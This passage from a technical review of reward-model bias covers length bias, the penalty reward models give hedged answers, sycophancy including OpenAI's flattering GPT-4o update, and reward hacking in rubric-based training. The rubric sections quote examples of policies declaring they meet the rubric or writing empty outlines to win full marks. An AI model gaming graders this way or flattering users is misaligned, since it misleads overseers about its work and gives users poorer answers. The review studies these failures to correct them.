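The simplest correction is a penalty for each token. Singhal and colleagues added (1 − length / N) × σ to the score, where N is a maximum desired length and σ is a running estimate of how much the scores vary. If N is 200 and σ is 1, each token lowers the score by 0.005, so 100 more tokens lower it by 0.5, whether they contain a necessary example or filler. With this penalty, the reward did not rise during training on WebGPT or Stack. On RLCD, the penalty shortened the policy's answers from 94 tokens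 to 72, but simulated labellers preferred them to the standard policy's answers only 44% of the time. Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty can also shift optimization towards other features.

A fixed penalty per token also works only if the bonus for length grows in proportion to length. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the score rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off or fell slightly. Suppose the undeserved bonus is 0.01 points per token up to 100 tokens and then stays at 1 point. A penalty of 0.01 points per token cancels the bonus for answers of up to 100 tokens, but a 300-token answer loses 3 points to offset a bonus of 1. A smaller penalty that cancels the bonus at 300 tokens would leave a 100-token answer with two thirds of its bonus.

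Fitting a curve avoids this problem. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) estimates the curve from a finished reward model's scores, without retraining the model. For each answer, the method fits a line to the scores of other answers of similar length, giving the closest lengths the most weight. The line's value at the answer's length is the estimated contribution of length, which the method subtracts from the score. For example, if this estimate is 2.2 at 200 tokens and 1.0 at 50 tokens, a 200-token answer that scores 2.5 ends up with 0.3, and a 50-token answer that scores 1.4 ends up with 0.4, so the shorter answer now ranks higher.

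That reversal is right only if the difference of 1.2 between the two averages was undeserved. If the longer answers scored higher because they were more useful, the subtraction removes credit they deserved. The curve may also reflect differences between prompts, as in the example of legal questions and greetings. *One Bias After Another* therefore warns that a correction fitted to pooled answers may not help choose among answers to one prompt. The paper's own method removes a length-related direction from the reward model's internal activations.

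Zhao and colleagues fit the curve during training. They first train an ordinary reward model, then train a small network to predict its scores from length alone. They then update the two in turn, penalising the reward model for any correlation with the network's predictions. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, overall accuracy hardly changed, but it fell from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs in which the longer answer was preferred and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% on pairs in which the shorter one was preferred.

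They then used the reward model to choose the best of eight answers. The chosen answers' average length fell from 148 tokens to 125, and their win rate against the starting model rose from 68.3% to 72.6%. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, with a statistical adjustment for its bias towards longer answers. ODIN's method reached 71.4% with even shorter answers.

Other methods separate length from quality inside the reward model. In *ODIN*, the model has two outputs, and the training loss is designed to put the length signal in one and the quality signal in the other. Developers discard the length output before reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues instead train a main model with 7 billion parameters together with a smaller one with 560 million, which they expect to learn simpler patterns. They add noise to the small model's input to obscure the meaning of the text, then discard that model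 after training.

This works because the main model learns mostly from pairs in which length gives the wrong prediction. In a simplified version, the two models' scores are added together. Suppose the small model scores the longer answer 2 points higher. If people chose that answer, the combined model already predicts their choice with 88% probability, so training adjusts the main model only slightly. If they chose the shorter answer, the adjustment is about seven times as large. The risk is that the small model also learns something about quality, which developers then discard along with it.

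Bu and colleagues keep the length output and add another that reads the prompt and sets how much length should count:

score = quality score + weight for this prompt × length score

On WebGPT, this raised accuracy from 62.2% to 63.2%. Answers from the policy trained on the corrected model averaged 228 tokens, compared with 261 for the policy trained on the uncorrected one. GPT-4o preferred the new policy's answers in 37% of comparisons and the old policy's in 28%, and rated the rest as ties. Any GPT-4o bias towards longer answers would have favoured the old policy, so it can't explain the improvement.

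## Do reward models prefer confident and agreeable answers to correct ones?

Reward models often prefer confident and agreeable answers to correct ones. Most tested models score a confident statement well above a hedged one, sometimes by enough that a confident wrong answer beats a hedged right one. Many also favour a wrong answer when the user has suggested it.

### The penalty for hedging

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that the 2023 DeBERTa reward model described earlier strongly penalized hedging. They had it score answers to questions about capital cities, worded in 30 common phrasings. Plain statements, such as "It's Nouakchott", averaged 4.03. Emphatic ones, such as "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott", averaged 0.82, and hedged ones, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott", averaged −1.86.

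Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies implies that the plain reply wins more than 99% of the time. Emphasis also lowered the score, so a policy trained on this reward model would mostly learn to leave out statements of confidence or doubt.

Readers take plain statements as confident. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people trivia questions with only the opening words of an AI system's reply. They relied on the system nearly 90% of the time when the reply opened with an emphatic phrase, and about as often when it opened plainly. When it opened with a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

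The human labels used to train this reward model also favour plain texts over hedged ones, but only slightly. In its training datasets, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and emphatic phrases in 2.95% of rejected texts and 2.72% of chosen ones. Labellers chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. If that means a split of 54.5 to 45.5, a reward gap of 0.18 points would be enough to match it, far less than the 5.89 points on the capital-city questions. Part of the difference may be legitimate, since a hedge is less useful in a reply that names a city than in a long summary. But as with length, the reward model seems to have learned a strong preference from a slight one in the data.

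Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-3 and Llama 2 models from before and after RLHF, using prompts that asked for an expression of certainty. The earlier models used more hedges than emphatic phrases, and the RLHF-trained models did the reverse. This fits the reward model scores, since the prompts ruled out plain statements and emphatic answers scored higher than hedged ones. The evidence is only suggestive, because the study didn't test the reward models that the developers had used. Across nine language models from 2023, 47% of the answers with an emphatic phrase were wrong.

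### Stated confidence scores

A hedge changes an answer's tone and length as well as its stated confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) varied only the stated confidence. They took answers from RewardBench, added a prompt asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10, and appended either a random low score (0 to 3) or a random high one (7 to 10).

The reward models consistently preferred the high score, which is defensible for a good answer, but they did so for the rejected answers in RewardBench too. When the researchers gave the rejected answer a high score and the chosen answer a low one, the reward models picked the rejected answer much more often than before.

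Policies show a similar pattern. Leng and colleagues tested models from before and after RLHF on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. The models gave a wide range of confidence scores before RLHF and mostly high ones after it.

To correct the bias, the researchers fine-tuned a reward model on both versions of each answer, with this loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log sigmoid(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

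The first term trains the reward model to prefer high confidence on the better answer, and the second trains it to prefer low confidence on the worse one. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA. Both reinforcement learning runs included prompts that asked for a confidence score.

| | Calibration error | Separation of right from wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.21 | 0.59 | 72% |
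| Trained on the original reward model | 0.22 | 0.51 | 77% |
| Trained on the corrected reward model | 0.12 | 0.56 | 77% |

The correction nearly halved the calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. But the policy's confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well than before reinforcement learning. Separation is the chance that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A model that is right 77% of the time and whose stated confidence is always 77% has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. Much of the improvement in calibration may therefore come from lower confidence on all answers.

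The loss also treats the chosen answer as correct, though it may only be the better of two wrong answers. In that case, training teaches the reward model to favour confidently stated mistakes.

Leng and colleagues' second method leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during training. It removes the confidence score from the policy's answer, scores what remains, and compares the result with a running average of recent scores:

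reward = score + 2 × (score − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Here stated confidence runs from 0 to 1. If an answer scores 1.5 and the average is 1.0, a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.4 to the reward and a confidence of 0.1 subtracts 0.4. If the answer scores 0.5 instead, the signs reverse. On CommonsenseQA, this method cut the calibration error to 0.05.

The formula is weak because it compares scores across prompts, and as explained earlier, such comparisons mean little for a reward model trained on preference pairs. If poems tend to score higher than answers to tax questions, the formula rewards the policy for sounding sure about poems and unsure about tax, regardless of which answers are correct.

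### Hedged but right, plain but wrong

*One Bias After Another* proposes that a reward model should rank answers in this order, from best to worst: correct and unhedged, correct but hedged, wrong but hedged, wrong and unhedged. A wrong answer ranks higher when it is hedged because the reader can see that it might be wrong.

The study tested five reward models on questions from four benchmarks covering mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy in choosing it over an unhedged wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. The DeBERTa model's accuracy had little room to fall because it was close to chance even without the hedge.

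On school mathematics, all five reward models preferred a wrong answer stated plainly to a correct answer that was hedged more than half the time. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench2 leaderboard at the time of testing, did so 73.5% of the time. A policy trained on such scores would earn more reward for stating a wrong answer plainly than for expressing doubt about a correct one.

A penalty for hedging would make more sense if it applied mainly when the reward model identified the correct answer. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the penalty hardly depended on this. On MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, that model preferred the plain version of the correct answer to the hedged one on 99.7% of the questions it got right and 98.6% of those it got wrong. AllenAI-Llama-8B did much better on one benchmark, PlausibleQA, where it preferred the plain version on 84.6% of the questions it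 got right and 23.5% of those it got wrong.

In another test, the researchers labelled each correct answer as low, medium or high confidence and recorded which label scored highest. They then checked whether reward models preferred higher confidence on the questions they could answer correctly. Before any correction, the rank correlation between preferred confidence and correctness ranged from 0.00 for the DeBERTa model to 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, so even the best model's preference only weakly predicted correctness.

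All the hedged answers in the first test used the same vague phrase. A specific warning, such as naming the step in a calculation that needs checking, might score better and would be more useful. The researchers reduced the penalty for hedging by removing an uncertainty-related direction from the models' activations. Other corrections can make the problem worse. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiments, a length penalty made the policy's answers more confident.

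### When should confidence pay?

A correct answer stated plainly deserves a higher score than a hedged one, because the reader can act on it without checking. A reward model over-credits confidence when a confident tone also raises the scores of wrong answers, or when it affects the score more than correctness does.

Suppose a plain statement scores 1 point higher than a hedged one when the answer is right and 2 points lower when it is wrong. If p is the policy's chance of being right, the plain statement scores higher on average when p > 2(1 − p), which means p is above two thirds. Below that, hedging scores higher.

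Developers can move this threshold by changing the gain for a plain correct answer or the loss for a plain mistake. If the loss is nine times the gain, hedging is the better choice whenever the chance of being right is below 90%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a lower threshold might be acceptable for entertainment than for a critical task. But if a reward model scores plain answers higher even when they are wrong, there is no threshold, and hedging lowers the reward however unsure the policy is. If the reward model always scores hedged answers higher, the policy learns to hedge everything.

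Hedging everything would also be a failure, as one experiment by Zhou and colleagues helps to show. Players saw 50 questions about capital cities, each with an AI system's answer, and half the answers were wrong. They gained 1 point for relying on a right answer, lost 1 for relying on a wrong one, and scored 0 for choosing to look it up. If the system hedged only its mistakes, a player who relied on its confident answers and looked up the hedged ones would score 25. The same player would score 0 if the system hedged everything, and also 0 if it sounded certain about everything, because the gains and losses would cancel out.

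Players made the right decision 97% of the time when the system hedged correctly. In a second version, the system hedged five correct answers early in the game, and accuracy in the miscalibrated rounds was 66%. In a third, it expressed certainty about five wrong answers, and accuracy was 76%. Needless hedging therefore lowered accuracy more at first, but once the system's wording became reliable, accuracy recovered to 98% after needless hedging and only 86% after false certainty. The difference in recovery matters more than the exact figures, because each version had just 25 players and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth.

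### Siding with a mistaken user

Reward models can also favour agreement with the user too readily. To measure this, *One Bias After Another* added a suggested answer to the user's question. For each reward model, the researchers kept only the questions it had answered correctly without a suggestion, because it can be reasonable to defer to a user when one doesn't know the answer.

| Reward model | Agreed when the user was wrong | Agreed when the user was right |
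|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

The last column is a control, since these models had already chosen the correct answer and a user suggesting the same answer shouldn't have changed their choice. Yet the DeBERTa model then chose it only 60.2% of the time. A model guessing among four options would get a quarter of the questions right by luck, so those questions would be included in the test, and it might well choose differently after any change to the prompt. DeBERTa's 63.3% is therefore poor evidence that it prefers agreement. The evidence is much clearer for AllenAI-Llama-8B, which almost always kept the right answer when the user suggested it but abandoned it more than half the time when the user suggested a wrong one.

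In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, by contrast, reward models were slightly less sycophantic than people. The questions in that test contained opinions instead of factual mistakes, so a reward model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

Agreement is harder to correct than a dislike of hedging. In the study, removing a direction linked to agreement from the models' activations did not reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. A scorer can detect a hedge from the wording alone, but detecting misplaced agreement requires information about whether the user is right.

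### How a small gap becomes a large one

Shapira and colleagues found that on roughly 30% to 40% of questions containing a user's mistake, reward models scored answers that agreed with the user higher on average than answers that corrected the mistake. The rate was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer by asking "Are you sure?" than when the user suggested an answer at the start. It was similar for three reward models ranging in size from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

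A modest gap in reward on such questions can have a large effect, as in the earlier example of the compliment. Suppose every agreeing answer to a question scores 0.3 above every correction, and β is 0.1. If the starting model agrees with the mistake in 20% of its answers, the trained policy agrees with it in 83%.

The result also depends on how often the starting model makes the mistake. With the same gap and β, an initial agreement rate of 1% rises to 17%, and one of 0.1% rises to 2%. If the starting model almost always corrects the user, training has little agreement to amplify.

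Best-of-N selection can amplify even a tiny scoring advantage for agreeing answers, because it picks the highest-scoring answer however small its lead. If every agreeing answer scores 0.01 above every correction, best-of-16 will choose an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the 16 samples agrees. For a model that agrees 20% of the time, that happens in about 97% of sets of 16. Real scores overlap, so the effect is usually smaller.

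Shapira and colleagues also compared a model before and after reinforcement learning, and found that it agreed with users' mistakes more often afterwards. This is consistent with their account, but comparing two checkpoints can't show how much of the change the reward gap caused. The gap is also hard to measure. The researchers used one system prompt to produce agreeing answers and another to produce corrections, so the agreeing answers may have sounded more assertive or encouraging. They acknowledge that reward models may have responded partly to this tone. A penalty for hedging could therefore be mistaken for a preference for agreement.

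They propose subtracting a penalty from agreeing answers to questions where the user is mistaken. In the notation used here, the penalty is

β × log(average of exp(r / β) for agreeing answers / average of exp(r / β) for corrections)

or zero if that number is negative. When every agreeing answer scores exactly 0.3 above every correction, the penalty is 0.3. When scores vary, it depends on β. In the earlier example of a feature that usually scores poorly but occasionally scores very well, the penalty is zero with β at 10 and about 0.40 with β at 1.

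The penalty keeps agreement at the starting model's level. Shapira and colleagues prove that it otherwise changes the trained policy as little as possible. It doesn't remove sycophancy already present before training, and it needs a reliable way to detect both the user's mistake and the policy's agreement with it. A policy could learn to avoid explicit agreement but still endorse the mistake through selective emphasis. The researchers haven't tested the penalty in training.

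They also suggest that human labels might favour agreement because a labeller who shares the user's misconception will see the agreeing answer as correct. They therefore conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, but they haven't tested this either.

### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect labels in this way, since the person rating an answer is usually the person who asked the question. OpenAI began using those ratings as an additional reward signal in an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and started to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The experiments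 above measured a narrower behaviour, agreement with factual errors.

OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals. The company believes the changes in this update, taken together, weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers, and that this probably amplified the shift. The update also included newer data and changes to memory, and OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own.

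Changing the weights alone can turn a penalty into a bonus. Suppose the main signal subtracts 0.5 for flattery and the ratings signal adds 0.6. If the main signal has all the weight, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.5. If the main signal has 40% of the weight and the ratings signal has 60%, flattery raises the total by 0.16. With β at 0.1, that 0.16 bonus would make flattering answers about five times as likely relative to other answers.

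These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account does not include the real ones. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no training run without the ratings signal. The account is therefore better evidence that combining several plausible improvements can worsen sycophancy than evidence of how much the thumbs-up data contributed. In a shorter post a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

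OpenAI's pre-release tests did not stop the update. Scores on its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and gave more weight to the users' response. Its user trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the update had added to training. If users rate flattering answers higher, a more flattering model will do better in such a trial. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials go well.

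## How can an answer earn credit by restating the rubric?

An answer can earn credit for a criterion it doesn't meet if the judge mistakes words about the criterion for the content the criterion requires. The answer might repeat the criterion, claim to meet it, or only mention its topic. A better judge makes this mistake much less often, but even then an answer can meet most of a rubric's criteria and still be poor.

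### From criteria to a score

In rubric-based training, each prompt usually has its own rubric, often written by a language model. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists interpretability and control among the main reasons to use rubrics. A developer can see which criteria earned credit and change their weights.

The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, yes or no. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, then compute the reward as follows:

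reward = (weight of desired features present + weight of faults avoided) / total weight

Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood pressure tablets. The rubric gives 5 points for explaining that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, 3 for naming a safer painkiller and 2 for advising the user to check with a pharmacist. An honest answer that explains the risk and advises checking with a pharmacist, but names no safer painkiller, scores 7/10, or 0.7.

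Another answer reads, "This answer explains how ibuprofen affects blood pressure and names a safer painkiller. Check with your pharmacist." It delivers only the advice about the pharmacist, so it should score 0.2. If the judge also gives credit for the explanation and the painkiller it only claims to provide, it scores 1.0, which is 0.3 more than the honest answer. With β at 0.1, training would multiply its probability relative to the honest answer by e^3, or about 20.

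The formula treats faults as negative criteria. If the rubric also has a 2-point criterion for recommending an unsafe dose, the total weight becomes 12, and even a blank answer scores 2/12 for avoiding the fault. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead subtracts the weight of each fault committed and divides by the weight of the desired features alone. This changes the scale of the scores but not the ranking of answers to the same prompt.

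A policy can restate rubric criteria even though it normally sees only the prompt during training, because many rubrics share generic criteria. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, give "well-organized" as an example, and note that a trick that satisfies a shared criterion earns reward on every prompt whose rubric includes it. A policy can also claim to meet all the criteria without knowing what they are.

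### Four substitutes for content

These shortcuts are easy to confuse. The table shows how each might look in an answer to the ibuprofen question.

| Shortcut | Example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Restating a criterion | "The effect of ibuprofen on blood pressure matters here." | What the effect is |
| Declaring it met | "This answer explains how ibuprofen affects blood pressure." | The explanation |
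| Praising the answer | "This is a thorough and accurate reply." | Any content to support the praise |
| Touching on the topic | "Painkillers can interact with other medicines." | The specific claim about ibuprofen |

A judge could guard against declarations and praise by ignoring whatever an answer says about itself. That wouldn't help with the sentence about painkillers, which is true and relevant. To reject that sentence, the judge has to compare it with exactly what the criterion asks for.

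### Answers that certify themselves

Wang, Shi and colleagues observed that declarations became common during training. They used science questions from RubricHub, a collection of prompts with generated rubrics. They gave each rubric to a larger teacher model, which wrote answers intended to score well, and trained the policy to imitate those answers. They then trained the policy with reinforcement learning, using a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the judge.

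One task was to derive a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics, under a constraint. The policy's answer contained a description of the steps of a derivation, a claim to be at least 7,000 words long, and the sentence "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it full marks. A differently trained policy gave explicit formulas for the same task and scored 0.648.

After 600 steps, the researchers searched 4,096 answers for phrases that claimed correctness or mentioned the rubric, and flagged 3,082 of them (75.2%). The same judge then regraded the flagged answers under new instructions not to give credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text for each content criterion.

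The mean score for all 4,096 answers fell from 0.830 to 0.422. Since the unflagged quarter kept their original scores, the flagged answers must have lost about 0.54 each on average. The researchers also removed credit where a quotation was missing, was only a heading or only asked for an answer, which lowered the mean to 0.404.

The original scores had also stopped providing much training signal for the policy. For 41.2% of prompts, all eight sampled answers received full marks, so GRPO could not use the rubric score to favor any of them.

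The fall to 0.422 could exaggerate the problem if the new instructions also made the judge harsher on honest answers. A second policy offers only a weak check on this. Its mean score fell from 0.894 to 0.889 after regrading, but the judge regraded only the 1.7% of the policy's answers that the search had flagged. Those answers lost an average of roughly 0.3. Regrading a random sample of unflagged answers would have been a better control.

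Comparing the two policies is still informative because they had the same judge and the same kind of rubrics. The second policy started by writing its own answers and learning to match the probabilities that a teacher with access to the rubric gave for each next word fragment. Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that the first policy picked up claims of compliance by imitating complete answers that a teacher had written to score well. Reinforcement learning then amplified those claims.

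Another run repeated the first procedure without telling the teacher to maximise its score. The policy still learned to give empty answers, but this time it wrote outlines. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote instructions such as "Discuss the performance implications of defragmentation", and the judge gave it 30 points out of 30. After 896 steps, a rule that looked for lists of such instructions flagged 42.6% of answers, and regrading lowered the mean score from 0.677 to 0.362.

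### How judges give false credit

Answers earn most false credit without such obvious tricks. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger, more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B. They checked both judges against a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, three leading models from different companies.

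Every 25 training steps, they looked for criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They then calculated the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. The table also shows how often each judge agreed with the panel's majority on the original model's answers.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement before training | New credit the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
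| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

These figures are conservative because they require all three panel members to reject a criterion. Larger policies didn't avoid the problem. With the weak judge in medicine, the share started near 39% and rose by about 25 points for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

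A rising share of false credits doesn't by itself prove that the policy is exploiting the judge more. Suppose that early in training, 61 of 100 newly credited criteria are real gains and 39 are false. If real gains then fall to 21 while false ones stay at 39, the false share rises to 39/60, or 65%, although the judge makes no more mistakes than before.

Other results suggest that answers did get worse. With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with the strong judge kept improving and ended at 0.316. Each configuration had only one training run, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

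Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe 53,447 cases in which judges gave false credit, then grouped the descriptions into three types. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer supplied only some of them. An answer might say that ibuprofen raises blood pressure when the criterion also required the reason. In 34.6%, the judge acted as if the answer had stated something it hadn't. If the answer said only to avoid ibuprofen, the judge might infer the reason and give credit for an explanation. In the remaining 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

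The weak judge gave false credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the two made almost the same mix of mistakes, and that mix hardly changed during training. This suggests that the mistakes come from the difficulty of checking written criteria rather than from one model's quirks. However, the classification describes the judge's mistakes, so it doesn't show how many answers had claimed to succeed.

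### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

Even with perfect judging, a policy can score well by meeting the listed criteria and neglecting everything else. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by asking the panel to compare answers from the original model with answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't.

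The panel also rated the answers on seven-point scales without using the rubrics. Training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. Overall quality in medicine fell more than twice as much with the weak judge as with the strong one. The trained policy came closest to a tie in science with the strong judge, where it won 37.6% of comparisons made without rubrics.

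This probably happens because rubrics mostly list things to include. In a sample of 500 prompts, criteria that reward including a fact, warning or formatting made up 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require the judge to check that claims are true, or that something is absent, made up 8.6%. It is easier to list the facts a good answer should contain than all the ways an answer could mislead.

During training, answers went from satisfying 27.6% of the presence criteria to 42.5%, while the share of truth and absence criteria they satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. At the weights above, the rise adds about 13.4 points to a score out of 100 and the fall subtracts about 0.2. A policy could therefore become somewhat less accurate and still earn a much higher reward.

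Boilerplate safety advice can satisfy a presence criterion in the same way. In the ibuprofen example, "Check with your pharmacist" earns 0.2 without any knowledge of ibuprofen, and the judge is right to give that credit. The advice may be useful there, but a policy that learns to add it to every medical answer gains reward wherever a rubric includes a criterion for a warning, and readers can no longer tell which warnings matter. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as one plausible way for reward to rise more than answer quality, but they did not test it separately.

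The trained policy's answers were also much longer, so the panel may have marked them down partly for length, but length can't easily explain their lower ratings for factual correctness. The researchers also counted more incorrect claims in those answers. Longer answers contain more claims, though, so the number of errors can rise even if the error rate doesn't.

HealthBench is less useful for detecting this second problem. The policy trained with the strong judge kept improving on HealthBench, although the panel preferred the original model's answers when it judged without rubrics. Criteria that reward including something also make up 76.1% of HealthBench's weight, so a policy that learns to include more can score well on both HealthBench and the training rubrics. A rubric-based benchmark can be used to find a judge's mistakes, but it may have the same gaps as the training rubrics.

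### Which shortcuts does training find?

Real judges have several biases at once, which makes it hard to trace a policy's behaviour to any one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted known biases. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to an ordinary judge's score:

reward = ordinary score + 0.5 × (1 if the planted feature is present, otherwise 0)

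The planted features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular format. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each bonus, first on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset, and then on HealthBench. They used the ordinary score as a proxy for true quality. They counted reward hacking as starting once the bonus had clearly raised the reward and the feature was common among high-scoring answers.

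The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. The table compares the starting point with an odds ratio from the first 60 training steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones.

| Planted feature | Dataset | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
| Format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
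| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |
| Blessing phrases | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each dataset, features with higher odds ratios spread earlier. One explanation is that GRPO credits whole answers, so features common in good answers spread with them. Self-praise appeared more often in unsuccessful answers, so the ordinary score discouraged it at first.

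Six runs are too few for a firm conclusion, and the odds ratio doesn't account for how often the starting model produces a feature. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that two runs showed no hacking because the starting model rarely produced the planted features, which were blessing phrases in VerInstruct and a format in HealthBench. Rarity might also explain part of the delay for self-praise.

Self-praise appeared late in training but still harmed the model. On HealthBench, the original model scored 42.8. Ordinary training raised that to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. With the bonuses for certain words and for blessing phrases, the model scored 44.4 and 43.2, respectively. Self-praise also did the most damage on a separate test of instruction following. In both datasets, a short training run would have ended before self-praise appeared.

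The size of the planted bonus limits what we can learn about real judges from these experiments. Self-praise earned a bonus of 0.5, which is very large given that the researchers counted an answer as successful if its ordinary score was above 0.5. CHERRL shows how a policy responds once a judge has such a bias, but the regraded science answers are better evidence that an ordinary judge can have one.

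Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an agent to detect reward hacking, using a language model with tools for searching and analysing training logs. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the planted bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a shortcut that might explain the difference, and narrows down when that shortcut began to spread.

Across the six runs with hacking, the best version's estimates of when hacking began were off by 120 steps in total, or 20 per run on average. Most of that error came from the format run, where hacking developed gradually and its true start was hard to define. General-purpose coding agents were off by 198 to 420 steps in total. Simpler monitors that looked at one step at a time missed the hacking in three of the six runs. The comparison doesn't measure false alarms because every run contained hacking. Each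 run also had only one planted bias, which is probably easier to find than several at once.

### Asking the judge for evidence

Requiring the judge to quote the answer directly counters declarations. To give 5 points in the ibuprofen example, the judge would have to quote the sentence that explains the risk, and a program could check that the sentence appears in the answer. In the regrading of science answers, this check accounted for little of the change, and most of it came when the judge regraded the answers under new instructions. Those instructions both required quotations and warned about empty claims, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

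In a related grading prompt, Wang, Shi and colleagues list several substitutes for content, including copied criteria, claims of completeness and plans that the answer never carries out. They also instruct the judge not to penalise ordinary summaries or headings, and to keep any credit that other parts of the answer have earned.

A quotation shows that the answer contains some text, but the text may be false. For example, a judge can quote an answer's false claim that ibuprofen lowers blood pressure. Quotations are also of little use for checking that an answer avoids a fault, since no sentence can show that something is absent. The researchers used these checks to evaluate finished answers, so it isn't known whether a policy trained under them would learn to supply the content or just more convincing text to quote.

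### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues tried to make shortcuts less reliable with Rubric Dropout. At each training step, it removes a random part of the rubric, usually 30% to 50% of the criteria, and scores answers on the rest. It uses the same reduced rubric for all answers to the same prompt, so their scores remain comparable.

Dropping criteria makes some leads less dependable, though it doesn't change which answers lead on average. Suppose one answer leads by 5 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of five criteria. If each criterion independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers keep an average lead of 2.5 points before rescaling, but the standard deviation is 2.5 for the first and about 1.1 for the second. A trick that satisfies only one criterion therefore gives a noisier training signal than improvement across several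 criteria.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to check the results. In their 8-billion-parameter medical run without dropout, the score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from the training judge rose to 72%.

Dropout raised the stronger judge's score, averaged over steps 400 to 600, by up to 3 percentage points on a difficult part of HealthBench and up to 7 on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. For the 8-billion-parameter science policy, the share of criteria that the training judge credited but the stronger judge rejected fell from 37.3% to 29.5%.

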